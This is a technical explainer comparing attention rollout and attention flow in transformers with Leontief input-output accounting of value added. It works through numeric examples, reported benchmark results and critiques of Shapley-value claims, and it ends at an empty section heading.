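Flow takes far more computation than rollout. For $n$ tokens and $d$ layers, Abnar and Zuidema say the running time grows as $dn^2$ for rollout and $d^2n^4$ for flow, so doubling the length of the text multiplies rollout's time by 4 and flow's by 16. Their rollout figure is right for one output position, but scores for all positions take about $dn^3$ steps with ordinary matrix multiplication. In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) needed 1.4 to 2.1 seconds per prediction to compute flow on a personal computer for GPT-2, a small decoder, with a seven-word prompt. For longer texts they suggest skipping or merging layers, or grouping tokens, which makes the scores coarser.

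### The fixed residual weight

The least realistic number in either method is the weight of 0.5, which would be right if the attention output and the old hidden state always had equal influence. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) single out this assumption as rollout's drawback in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. The table uses the attention patterns of the three-token decoder to show how much the rollout scores for the last position depend on this weight. The residual connection has a weight of 0, 0.5 or 0.8, and attention has the rest.

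| Residual weight | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.215 | 0.425 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.070 | 0.224 | 0.706 |

The attention patterns are identical in all three rows, yet a different token comes first each time.

Measurements suggest that the last row is the most realistic for BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues calculated that with a weight of 0.5, other positions would supply nearly half of each attention block's output in BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, but they measured only 16 to 19 percent. Over twelve layers, the path on which a token stays at its own position would keep about 0.03 percent of the weight under rollout's assumption, compared with about 8 percent under the measured average.

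Changing 0.5 to 0.8 everywhere wouldn't solve the problem, because the share varies. In BERT-base, the measured share from other positions ranged from 1.3 to 61.3 percent, depending on the token and layer. It also varied with model size, averaging 37 percent in BERT-tiny and 15 percent in BERT-large. Some models learn how strongly to weight each branch. Rola mentions DINOv2, a vision transformer that multiplies the output of each branch by trained factors.

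In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) tested replacing the fixed residual weight with a measured one. They trained BERT-base for three tasks (judging film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and detecting hate speech) and compared rollout scores with gradient times input. With no residual connection, the average rank correlations were −0.11, −0.06 and 0.12. With the fixed weight of 0.5, they were −0.24, −0.05 and 0.13, which is worse for film reviews and barely better for the other two tasks. With the measured weights, they rose to 0.19, 0.27 and 0.53. Gradient times input is an imperfect standard because it can miss an input that the output depends on heavily. But the attention weights are the same in all three versions, so the residual weight alone accounts for the difference.

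### What else the scores leave out

Averaging over heads is exact only if every head has the same value path, because otherwise it matters which head attended to a token. In practice, averaging can hide the head that matters. Metzger and colleagues gave the sentence "John is a good killer" to a RoBERTa model trained to classify tweets, and the model put the probability of a negative sentiment at 89 percent. Adding a smiling emoji cut this to 10 percent and made "positive" the most likely label. Attention flow still ranked "killer" as the most important word and gave the emoji little weight. When they computed flow for each head separately, some heads had a flow of 1.0 to the emoji.

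Computing every head separately treats each head as if its input came only from the same-numbered head in the layer below, but its input is a hidden state to which all the heads below have contributed. For a single head, Abnar and Zuidema propose using that head's attention pattern at the layer of interest and averaged patterns in the layers below.

Neither method accounts for the value path. A head may attend strongly to a token but copy almost nothing from it, because the value path maps that token's hidden state to a very short vector. Rollout still counts the full attention weight. *LIG* (2026) points out that rollout depends only on attention weights and ignores the size of the value vectors and the effect of the MLP. Weighting by value vectors solves part of the problem. The MLP is harder to include because it is nonlinear, so its output doesn't split into one part per input. For that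 reason, Modarressi and colleagues left out its direct effect even from their extended version of rollout.

Rollout and flow describe the hidden state at a position, so their scores also don't depend on which output the user asks about. The tokens of "the key to the cabinets" get the same scores whether the user asks why the model favours "is" or why it doesn't favour "are" more. The scores can't be negative either. In one sentence about an "article" on large "systems", Abnar and Zuidema's model correctly chose a singular verb. Both methods gave high scores to "article", which supports that choice, and to "systems", which suggests a plural verb, so a user would have to work out from grammar which word helped.

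### The original experiments

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on their six-layer encoder that predicts verb number. They used the same 2,000 sentences as for raw attention and the same blank-out test, which replaces tokens with an unknown-word marker. The table gives the average rank correlations for the position that feeds the classifier.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
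| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the final layer, rollout and flow do much better than raw attention, and their results vary less between sentences (standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.22, compared with 0.39). Flow reaches its best level by layer 3, but by the final layer the two methods perform about equally well. Flow has a clearer advantage in the comparison with input gradients, where the final-layer correlations are 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema concluded that flow is the more reliable method.

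But raw attention in layer 1 has a correlation of 0.69, almost as high as the best scores in the table. Someone who looked only at the first layer would have learned about as much about this model as someone who used rollout, though they would have had to know which layer to look at, a choice that rollout removes.

The first column also suggests a problem with the residual correction. In layer 1, rollout and flow differ from raw attention only by that correction, which halves every weight in the row and then adds 0.5 to the position's own weight, leaving the other tokens in the same order. So the drop from 0.69 to 0.32 presumably comes from moving one token, the artificial one that feeds the classifier, to the top of the ranking.

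The results on a pretrained model were much weaker. For DistilBERT, a six-layer model trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with input gradients on 100 examples. At the final layer, the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. They ran no blank-out test on this model, so it isn't clear whether the attention scores or the gradients were less accurate.

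"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" also examines how BERT fills in a missing "his" or "her" in two sentences. In "The author talked to Sara about [blank] book", the scores from both attention rollout and attention flow were consistent with the model's choice of pronoun. In "Mary convinced John of [blank] love", only the flow scores were. Two examples are too few to show which method is better.

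### Are attention flows Shapley values?

*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) claims to prove that flow has the theoretical guarantees that raw attention lacks. Others, including Eggen and colleagues, have repeated the claim. Whether it is true depends on which players and which function $v$ define the game.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky use a game in which the players are the nodes of one layer, such as the input tokens, and $v(S)$ is the amount of flow that passes through the tokens in $S$. They compute the maximum flow once, for the complete network, and don't recompute it for smaller groups. Blocking a token then lowers the total by the amount that was flowing through it, whichever other tokens are present. Its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all orders of adding the tokens, therefore equals its outflow.

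Metzger and colleagues objected that tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity in later layers. Suppose a position attends to each of two tokens with weight 0.5, but the output attends to that position with a weight of only 0.5. Either token alone can send 0.5 to the output, but both together can still send only 0.5, so what one token adds depends on whether the other is included. A single maximum flow could also assign all 0.5 to one token even though the two are interchangeable, which would violate one of Shapley's conditions.

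In the three-token decoder, too, the total flow to the last position is 1 when all three tokens share the network, and many different splits achieve it. Recomputing the maximum flow for every subset of tokens gives a proper game. Tokens 1 and 2 can send 0.80 together, and either of them can send 0.95 together with token 3. The Shapley values of this game are in the last row.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
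|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.215 | 0.425 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Flow, one token at a time | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 1.70 |
| Flow, all tokens together | 0.05 to 0.45 | 0.05 to 0.65 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 1 |
| Shapley values of the recomputed flow | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 1 |

Token 2 has the highest score under rollout and under separate flows, but token 3 has the highest Shapley value. It adds the most because it can fill a link that the other two tokens can't fill without it.

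Metzger and colleagues repair the theorem by computing a separate flow for each token and defining $v(S)$ as the sum of the flows of the tokens in $S$. In that game, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.60 are the Shapley values. The result is trivial, as they say, because the same definition would turn any list of numbers into Shapley values, including the rollout scores that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say can't be Shapley values. So although the repaired theorem is correct, it gives no reason to prefer flow.

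None of these games uses the model's output as its payoff. Shapley values for a prediction would require $v(S)$ to be the model's output when only the tokens in $S$ are present. Removing "key" from the input would change the attention weights between the remaining tokens, but the flow games keep the weights from the full text. Like attention flow itself, they also ignore the value path, the MLP and the final logits.

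Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge part of this limitation, saying that the total flow reflects the model's confidence but not whether its prediction is correct. But the total flow into a single position can't reflect confidence either, because it is always exactly 1 for any text and any model. The weights on the links to the output sum to 1, so the flow can't exceed 1, and rollout already provides a flow that reaches this limit. The guarantee that a token with no influence gets a score of zero also has little practical value here. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so every token that the output can read from has some flow.

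### Generalized Attention Flow

In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) raise a different objection to the 2021 proof. The maximum flow is often not unique, so a token's outflow isn't well defined. They built the same network twice, with the links pointing in opposite directions, and ran the same kind of solver on both. The total flow was the same each time, but the individual flows differed for every number of tokens and layers they tried. This objection doesn't apply to Abnar and Zuidema's original scores, because each score is the size of a maximum flow for one token, which is unique even when several routes achieve it.

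Generalized Attention Flow changes both the capacities and the way of choosing a flow. One version keeps the averaged attention weights as capacities. Another uses the gradient of the chosen output with respect to each attention weight, and a third multiplies each weight by its gradient. Both gradient versions set negative values to zero before averaging over heads. Using gradients makes the scores depend on which output the user wants to explain, which fixes one weakness of the original attention flow. The scores still can't be negative. A link gets no capacity from any head where it works against the chosen output, so the method leaves out evidence against the prediction. The capacities also contain no identity matrix, so nothing in the flow network represents the residual connection.

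To pick one flow, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht use a barrier method, a standard technique in optimisation. If $F$ is the total flow, $f_e$ the flow on link $e$ and $u_e$ its capacity, the method minimises

$$-F - \mu \sum_{e} \big[\log f_e + \log(u_e - f_e)\big]$$

while keeping inflow equal to outflow at every node. The logarithms make it very costly for a link to be nearly empty or nearly full, so the solution keeps away from both extremes where it can. For any positive $\mu$ there is exactly one solution. As $\mu$ shrinks, its total approaches the maximum flow. Applied to the attention links of the three-token decoder, with $\mu$ close to zero, this gives about 0.227, 0.396 and 0.377.

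These numbers are unique, but they aren't the Shapley values of the recomputed flow, which were 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht prove that their scores are Shapley values, but their proof again defines a group's value as the sum of its tokens' outflows in one fixed solution, so it holds for the same trivial reason as before. The barrier determines which flow to report through a mathematical convention unrelated to how the transformer works.

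The case for the method therefore depends on its results. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tested it on BERT models for five classification datasets. They masked the top-scoring 10 percent of tokens, then 20 percent, and so on up to 90 percent, and recorded the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. A larger fall means the top-scoring tokens mattered more to the prediction.

| | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
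|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow with attention weights | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Flow with weights times gradients | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |
| Best of 13 other methods | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.443 | 0.434 | 0.396 |

Attention flow with weights times gradients came first on four of the five datasets. Its lead was large only on IMDB, a set of film reviews, and was 0.005 or less on Amazon and AG News. Two other methods did better on Yelp. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht suggest that slang and typing errors in the restaurant reviews caused this, but the other methods were tested on the same reviews.

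The new version beats flow with plain attention weights on every dataset, which shows that the gradients help. The results leave open whether maximum flow helps, because the table has no row for multiplying the same gradient-weighted matrices together, as rollout does.

The version with weights times gradients does less well on another of Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's measures, which is how far the model's F1 score falls when they mask the top tokens. It doesn't come first on any of the five datasets. On AG News, a set of news articles, the F1 score fell only to 0.64 with this version but to 0.61 with plain rollout, which had the worst AG News result in the table above.

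For one ten-word sentence, rollout took 0.15 seconds and the flow versions took about 2.3 seconds, slightly less than integrated gradients. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht say their method's main limitation is its running time on longer texts.

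## How do economists trace value added through stages of production?

Economists were dividing a product's value among its sources long before anyone did something similar for transformers. The price of a loaf of bread goes to the baker, who bought flour from a miller, who bought grain from a farmer, who bought diesel. The value added at each stage is what a producer receives minus what it pays other producers for inputs, and it goes to that producer's workers and owners. Supply chains also loop, since oil refineries need machines and machine makers need fuel, so tracing inputs back one supplier at a time may never end.

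Economists trace value added through stages of production with input-output accounting. Wassily Leontief developed the method, starting with tables of the US economy for 1919 and 1929, and won the Nobel Prize in economics for it in 1973. It divides each product's price into shares according to where the value was added, and the shares add up exactly to the price.

### A table of purchases

Suppose an economy has two sectors, farming (sector 1) and food processing (sector 2). Their sales in one year, in millions of dollars, are:

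| | To farming | To food processing | To final demand | Gross output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| Food processing | 10 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| Value added | 70 | 30 | | |
| Gross output | 100 | 100 | | |

Each row lists a sector's sales and each column its purchases. Food processors buy 30 million dollars' worth of crops from farms and 40 million of goods such as flour from each other. Farms buy 10 million of animal feed from food processors. Final demand is sales to households and other final users. The two sectors' sales total 200 million, but their value added is only 100 million, the same as final demand.

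In his Nobel lecture (Nobel Prize, 2018), Leontief described value added and final demand as flows to and from things outside the system. When economists add rows and columns to the table, some of these flows become internal, so what counts as an original source depends on what the table includes. Real tables are much larger than this one. The OECD (2026) publishes one that covers 50 industries in 80 economies, plus the rest of the world.

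Dividing each column by the buyer's gross output gives the coefficient matrix $A$ and the value-added shares $v$:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = (0.7,\ 0.3)$$

The second column means that a dollar's worth of processed food takes 30 cents of farm goods and 40 cents of other processed food. The remaining 30 cents is the food processor's own value added.

### The Leontief inverse

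To deliver one dollar of food to households, the economy has to produce more than one dollar of output, because some output gets used up along the way. Bartolucci, Caccioli and colleagues (2020), in *Inversion-free Leontief inverse*, write the requirement as $x = Ax + d$, where $d$ is final demand, $x$ is total output and $Ax$ is the output that producers use as inputs. Solving for $x$ gives

$$x = (I-A)^{-1}d, \qquad (I-A)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.333 & 0.667 \\ 0.222 & 1.778 \end{pmatrix}$$

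This matrix is the Leontief inverse. Its second column shows that one dollar of food for final users requires 0.667 dollars of farm output and 1.778 dollars of food output, or about 2.44 dollars in total.

The inverse is also the sum of an endless series:

$$(I-A)^{-1} = I + A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$$

$I$ stands for the final goods themselves, $A$ for the inputs to them, $A^2$ for the inputs to those inputs, and so on. According to Bartolucci and colleagues, the largest eigenvalue of $A$ must be smaller than 1 in size for the series to converge. Here it is 0.5, so after the first few rounds, each round is about half as large as the one before.

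Economists trace the value in one dollar of food by multiplying each industry's output at each round of production by its value-added share. The food processor adds 30 cents of value and spends the other 70 cents on inputs. Farms receive 30 of those 70 cents and keep 70 percent as value added, or 21 cents. Other food processors receive 40 cents and keep 30 percent, or 12 cents. The remaining 37 cents go to suppliers further back.

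| Round | Farming | Food processing | Still to be divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.120 | 0.370 |
| 2 | 0.126 | 0.057 | 0.187 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 0.028 | 0.094 |
| All rounds | 0.467 | 0.533 | 0 |

One dollar of food contains 46.7 cents of value from farming and 53.3 cents from food processing. Less than half of the farming share comes from the crops that the final producer buys directly.

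The shares sum to 1 because every dollar that a producer receives either stays there as value added or goes to a supplier, where the same division happens again. The undivided part shrinks towards zero. In matrix form, each value-added share is 1 minus the sum of its column in $A$, so $v = \mathbf{1}(I-A)$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a row of ones. Multiplying both sides by the Leontief inverse gives

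$$v(I-A)^{-1} = \mathbf{1}$$

The shares add up for any number of sectors, with or without loops, because value added is defined as whatever remains after purchases. That they add up is therefore no evidence that each share is right.

Calculating the total of 2.44 dollars takes much less information than calculating the shares. Bartolucci and colleagues proved that in large random tables, such totals depend, on average, only on how much each sector buys overall, and found that the resulting formula worked well on real national tables. For food, the formula gives 1 + 0.7/(1 − 0.5) = 2.4, where 0.7 is the proportion of its output that the food sector spends on inputs and 0.5 is the average across sectors. The formula doesn't use the individual coefficients, so it can't show how much of the value came from farms.

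### Ranking supply chains

Each round of the series combines several supply chains. Farming's 0.126 in round 2 consists of 0.084 from farms that supply the food processors' suppliers (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7) and 0.042 from farms that supply other farms (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.7). Round 3 has four chains that start at a farm, and the number doubles with every further round. A table with thousands of rows has too many chains to list, so economists look for the ones that contribute the most.

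This method is called structural path analysis. *Structural path decomposition* (Wood and Lenzen, 2009) describes the method's basic idea as unravelling the Leontief inverse using the series. The paper traces greenhouse gas emissions by replacing each sector's value-added share with its emissions per dollar of output. One of its examples of a long chain is the electricity used to make the steel for a train that a consumer rides.

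Wood and Lenzen used the method to explain why Australia's emissions changed between 1995 and 2005. On the chain from livestock to meat and dairy to households, lower emissions per dollar of livestock output cut emissions by 1,078 kilotonnes a year, while rising spending per person added 911 kilotonnes. The six largest effects economy-wide almost cancelled out, so they cannot be seen in the national total. But the table had only 30 sectors and treated sheep and cattle as one industry with the same emissions per dollar, although the two differ considerably. Wood and Lenzen warn that policy would need a more detailed model.

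The method originally handled loops differently. Defourny and Thorbecke (1984), in *Structural Path Analysis and Multiplier Decomposition within a Social Accounting Matrix Framework*, follow only elementary paths, which never visit the same sector twice. A path's direct influence is the product of its coefficients. Multiplying this by a factor that accounts for all the loops touching the path gives its total influence. The total influences of all elementary paths between two sectors add up to the global influence, which is the entry for those sectors in the Leontief inverse.

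In the two-sector economy, the only elementary path between food and farming is the direct purchase. Its direct influence is 0.3, which the loops multiply by 2.22 to give 0.667, the same value as in the inverse. Wood and Lenzen's version would list separate chains of 21, 8.4 and 4.2 cents, but here they all belong to this one path. Both versions give the same total, so the total is more reliable than any ranking of the routes that contribute to it.

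Defourny and Thorbecke applied their method to a table of South Korea's economy in 1968 that also included workers and households. An extra 1,000 won of demand for construction raised mining output by 68 won. Construction firms' own purchases from mines accounted for 25.1 percent of this increase, and the path through cement and other non-metallic products accounted for 26.3 percent. The paths through metal products and energy accounted for about 3 percent each. The rest was spread over many paths that each carried less than 2.5 percent.

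Paths with four or more steps very rarely carried more than half a percent of the effect between two sectors, but there are so many of them that together they can matter. Even a French table with only six sectors had 844 elementary paths. Including households added routes that an ordinary input-output table leaves out. For example, about 10 percent of the effect of mining on non-cereal farming went through miners' wages and the food their households bought. Defourny and Thorbecke call the study a demonstration because some of the estimates in its table were questionable.

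### Why exports count the same value several times

Customs offices record the full price of a good each time it crosses a border. Los and Timmer (2018), in *Measuring Bilateral Exports of Value Added*, describe four countries that each add one unit of value to a product and then export it. Their exports are 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, or 10 in total, but the finished product is worth 4.

The amount of double counting depends on the order of the stages. Koopman, Wang and Wei (2014), in *Tracing Value-Added and Double Counting in Gross Exports*, imagine a doll (presumably a large batch) sold in the United States for 1.5 million dollars. American producers add 1 million of the value, and five other countries add 100,000 each. Each country adds the same value whatever the order, but total trade is 1.5 million dollars if the American part goes in last and 7.5 million if it goes in first and travels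 through all five other countries.

Koopman and colleagues split a country's exports into parts that add up to the official figure. For example, suppose the two sectors above are two countries, with country 1 doing all the farming and country 2 all the food processing. Consumers in each country buy 40 million dollars of their own country's final goods and 10 million of the other's. Country 1 then exports 30 million of inputs and 10 million of final goods, for a total of 40 million. Country 2 exports 20 million.

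In the formulas, $b_{ij}$ is an entry of the Leontief inverse, $y_{ij}$ is the value of final goods made in country $i$ and consumed in country $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the total exports from $i$ to $j$. Koopman and colleagues derive eight terms, which come to the following amounts for country 1:

| Part of country 1's exports | Terms | Millions |
|---|---|---|
| Its own value, consumed abroad | $v_1b_{11}y_{12} + v_1b_{12}y_{22}$ | 28.00 |
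| Its own value, which comes back and is consumed at home | $v_1b_{12}y_{21} + v_1b_{12}a_{21}(1-a_{11})^{-1}y_{11}$ | 7.00 |
| Its own value, counted again | $v_1b_{12}a_{21}(1-a_{11})^{-1}e_{12}$ | 2.33 |
| Country 2's value | $v_2b_{21}y_{12} + v_2b_{21}a_{12}(1-a_{22})^{-1}y_{22}$ | 2.00 |
| Country 2's value, counted again | $v_2b_{21}a_{12}(1-a_{22})^{-1}e_{21}$ | 0.67 |

The total is 40 million. Country 1's value gets counted again when, for example, its crops come back as animal feed and the farms that use the feed export more crops. Koopman and colleagues call the two repeated items "pure double counted terms". These terms arise only if both countries export inputs as well as final goods.

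Countries with identical totals can have different positions in a supply chain. In another example from Koopman and colleagues, the United States and China each export 70 units, of which 46.7 are their own value consumed abroad. The remaining 23.3 units in each country's exports are the same American value, which leaves the United States in components and comes back in finished Chinese goods.

The correction can also reverse a conclusion. India's gross exports in 2004 suggested that it had a comparative advantage in business services, meaning that it specialised in them more than other countries did. After Koopman and colleagues traced the value added, India appeared to have a disadvantage. Countries such as Germany export many business services indirectly, inside manufactured goods, and gross figures count those services as manufacturing exports.

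### Deleting the flows instead

The derivation of the eight terms is long, and Los, Timmer and de Vries (2016), in a comment on the paper, describe it as motivated by "complex manipulation of basic accounting identities". They propose a shorter definition of the domestic value added in a country's exports, based on hypothetical extraction. They delete the exports from the table, recompute the country's gross domestic product (GDP, the total value added in the country), and subtract the result from actual GDP to get the domestic value added.

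For country 1, this means setting both its sales of inputs to country 2 and its sales of final goods there to zero:

$$A^{*} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d_1^{*} = 40$$

Country 1 now needs to produce only 40/(1 − 0.2) = 50 million, and 70 percent of that, or 35 million, is value added. Its actual GDP was 70 million, so its exports contain the remaining 35 million of domestic value. This equals the sum of the first two rows of the decomposition, 28 plus 7.

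The two methods give the same number. Koopman and colleagues present their work as an accounting exercise that divides up exports that took place, while extraction compares the actual economy with a hypothetical one without them. Both calculations use the same coefficients in the same linear model, so their agreement doesn't show that a real trade stoppage would halve country 1's GDP.

In the hypothetical economy, country 2 still produces about 92 million dollars of processed food, even though it no longer gets any crops from the only country that grows them. Los and Timmer caution that the hypothetical GDP is not a forecast. They call the difference between actual and hypothetical GDP an upper limit on the loss, because buyers and sellers would find substitutes. That limit doesn't seem to hold in this example. If country 2 couldn't make food without the crops, country 1's farms would also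 lose their animal feed, and the loss could exceed 35 million dollars.

Extraction makes the question explicit because the user has to choose which flows to delete. Los and Timmer show how much this choice matters with their four-stage chain. The second country adds one unit of value and sells its part to the third, the fourth finishes the product, and a fifth consumes it. Deleting the second country's direct sales credits its unit of value to trade with the third country, deleting the final stage credits it to the fourth, and deleting consumption credits it to the fifth. All three answers are correct, but someone studying a tariff between the second and third countries would want the first.

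When a production chain loops back through a country, the amounts of its value added calculated for separate trading partners can sum to more than the total. Suppose country R makes a part and exports it to S, which adds to it and sends it back. R then finishes the product and exports it to U. R adds one unit of value at each of its two stages. Deleting R's exports to S removes the value of the first stage, and deleting its exports to U removes the value of both. The two results sum to 3, although R added only 2, much as the removal scores for the product *ab* summed to twice the output.

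A rival measure avoids this by crediting only one unit to R's exports to U. Los and Timmer accept that this is valid accounting but call the choice "essentially arbitrary". An input-output table adds up a year of transactions without recording their order, so when there are loops, many different production networks could produce the same table. The effect has been small so far. In 2014, the amounts for separate partners exceeded the total by 1.8 percent for Germany and by less than 1 percent for China and the United States.

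Economists now routinely estimate how much of the value of a country's exports was added domestically. According to the OECD's *Global value chain repositioning*, this domestic value made up about 77.6 percent of gross exports across 41 economies in 2024. Foreign value accounted for about 22 percent of Germany's exports and 8 percent of US exports.

### What the model assumes

The calculations above treat the coefficients in $A$ as fixed. According to IMPLAN's *Input-Output Model Assumptions*, the documentation for a commercial input-output model, this means that if output rises by 10 percent, all inputs also rise by 10 percent, so there are no economies of scale. It also means that producers never substitute one input for another, so food processors keep using the same recipe even if crops become scarce.

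The Government of British Columbia also assumes in its own model that the economy adjusts immediately and that no industry runs out of capacity or workers. Defourny and Thorbecke likewise assume unused capacity and fixed prices. Assigning origins to goods also requires the proportionality assumption that everything a sector sells has the same mix of origins, whoever buys it.

Some of these assumptions matter much less for dividing up last year's value than for predicting a change. A bakery's oven may burn the same fuel whether it is half full or full. Fuel then accounts for a definite part of last year's bread sales, but one more loaf needs no extra fuel. The coefficient in $A$ is the average fuel per loaf, but predicting a change requires the marginal amount, the extra fuel for the next loaf.

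Defourny and Thorbecke point out the same problem with household spending. A matrix of average spending implies that a family that spends a fifth of its income on food will also spend a fifth of any pay rise on food. They describe an alternative matrix of marginal rates, but it requires data on how spending changes with income, which a single year's table doesn't contain.

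## What do rollout and value-added accounting share, and what do both assume?

Attention rollout is value-added accounting applied to hidden states. Both methods divide what a node holds among the nodes that supplied it, repeat the division for those nodes and their suppliers, and add up the shares over all routes. If we put the weights of all layers into one matrix, rollout's scores are a block of that matrix's Leontief inverse. Both methods also assume that a node passes on the same mix of content to every receiver, a weakness that economists have measured.

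### One matrix for all layers

The two-layer decoder with three tokens has nine nodes: three embeddings, three hidden states after layer 1 and three after layer 2. Let $N$ be a 9 × 9 matrix in which each row lists how much one node takes directly from each of the nine. The embeddings take nothing from other nodes, layer 1 takes from the embeddings, and layer 2 takes from layer 1. In blocks of 3 × 3,

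$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ A^{1} & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & A^{2} & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad N^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ A^{2}A^{1} & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad N^3 = 0$$

The superscripts on $A$ are layer numbers, while those on $N$ are powers. $N^2$ contains the weights of all two-step routes, which can only run from the embeddings to layer 2. A three-step route would need a third layer, so $N^3$ is zero and the series for the Leontief inverse stops:

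$$(I-N)^{-1} = I + N + N^2 = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 & 0 \\ A^{1} & I & 0 \\ A^{2}A^{1} & A^{2} & I \end{pmatrix}$$

To check this, multiply the sum by $I - N$. Everything cancels except $I - N^3$, which is $I$.

The bottom-left block links the embeddings to the final hidden states, and it is the rollout matrix $R = A^2A^1$. With the numbers from the example, the last row of the whole inverse is

$$(0.215,\ 0.425,\ 0.36,\ \ 0.05,\ 0.35,\ 0.6,\ \ 0,\ 0,\ 1)$$

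The first three entries are the rollout scores of the three tokens for the last position. The next three are that position's direct weights on the layer 1 states, and the final 1 is the state's weight on itself. With $t$ tokens and $L$ layers, $N$ has $t(L+1)$ rows, the series stops after $N^L$, and the bottom-left block of its sum is $A^L \cdots A^1$.

The economic matrix $A$ has a column for each buyer, while $N$ has a row for each receiver, so $N$ corresponds to the transpose of $A$. An embedding receives nothing from other nodes, so its value-added share is 1. Every later node has incoming weights that sum to 1, so its value-added share is 0. With these values, the economic identity that all shares of value add up to the price means that rollout scores sum to 1.

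Azarkhalili and Libbrecht put the positions of all layers into one matrix in the same way, with two extra nodes for the source and the target, but they use it to compute a maximum flow. Two other methods use the inverse, on graphs with one node per token instead of one per hidden state, to trace how prompt tokens affect an answer through the text that the model generates in between. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, compute $A(I-A)^{-1}$, which is the Leontief inverse without its first term, and compare their rule that incoming weights sum to one with the rule in rollout. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, use a version that can give longer paths less weight, with a formula from Leo Katz's 1953 paper on measuring status in social networks.

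An example from Yuan and colleagues shows why summing all the paths can matter. A model answered a question about a picture in which the relevant evidence was an officer's cap. The cap ranked 164th among 176 image patches when they counted only direct links to the answer, and 51st when they followed the single strongest path. When they summed all paths, including those through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge", it ranked 2nd. They presumably chose the example because it worked well, but it resembles the mining and construction case in South Korea, where many small paths together carried much of the effect.

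### Where the two methods differ

Supply chains contain loops, unlike a layered network. According to *On the structure of the world economy* (Kostoska, Stojkoski and Kocarev, 2020), every industry in every country supplies every other one directly or indirectly. The economic series therefore never ends, whereas every route through a transformer has exactly one step per layer. Generating text doesn't create loops either, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones. Loops do appear when a single attention matrix is applied repeatedly. In *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025) do this until the scores settle and use the result to rank the tokens, but the repeated steps no longer correspond to layers of the model.

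Value enters an economy at every stage of production, while rollout assumes that all content enters at the input. But transformers also add content in later layers. Many models add bias vectors, which are trained constants that don't depend on the text. MLPs are a harder case because their output depends on both the tokens and the trained weights. If an MLP responds to "Paris" by adding a vector that represents France, one could credit the token, the MLP or both, but rollout always gives all the credit to the tokens. The question of what to credit also arises in economics, where what counts as an original source depends on what the table includes.

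This choice can change the ranking. Suppose that 60 percent of the layer 1 state at position 2 came from that layer's own parameters. An economist would record a value-added share of 0.6 for that node and multiply its links to the embeddings by 0.4. The scores for the last position would change as follows:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Layer 1 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.215 | 0.425 | 0.36 | 0 |
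| With value added at position 2 | 0.152 | 0.278 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

Token 3 now comes first, although the attention patterns are the same. The Leontief inverse can easily handle such additions, but the hard part is deciding on the 60 percent.

Contributions to a hidden state can also cancel because they are vectors, unlike payments to a firm, which are non-negative numbers. If a position attends equally to two tokens, and the value path turns them into (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the result is (0, 0). Rollout would still attribute half of the result to each token.

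Allowing negative shares doesn't solve this. If two contributions along the same direction are 1.1 and −1, their sum is 0.1, and dividing by the sum gives shares of 11 and −10. Multiplying such shares through many layers can produce almost any value. Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero because, they say, the magnitudes otherwise become unstable, the signs oscillate and information cancels. They acknowledge that negative scores can represent real inhibitory effects, so their graph is stable partly because it leaves out evidence against the output. Yuan and colleagues also keep only positive contributions.

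Finally, an input coefficient summarises a year of transactions and may not describe any actual sale. A model computes new attention weights for every text, so they describe one run exactly. Coefficients are meant to be reused, and economists apply this year's table to next year's demand, with the risks described earlier. There is much less reason to apply one sentence's attention weights to another sentence.

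### The proportionality assumption

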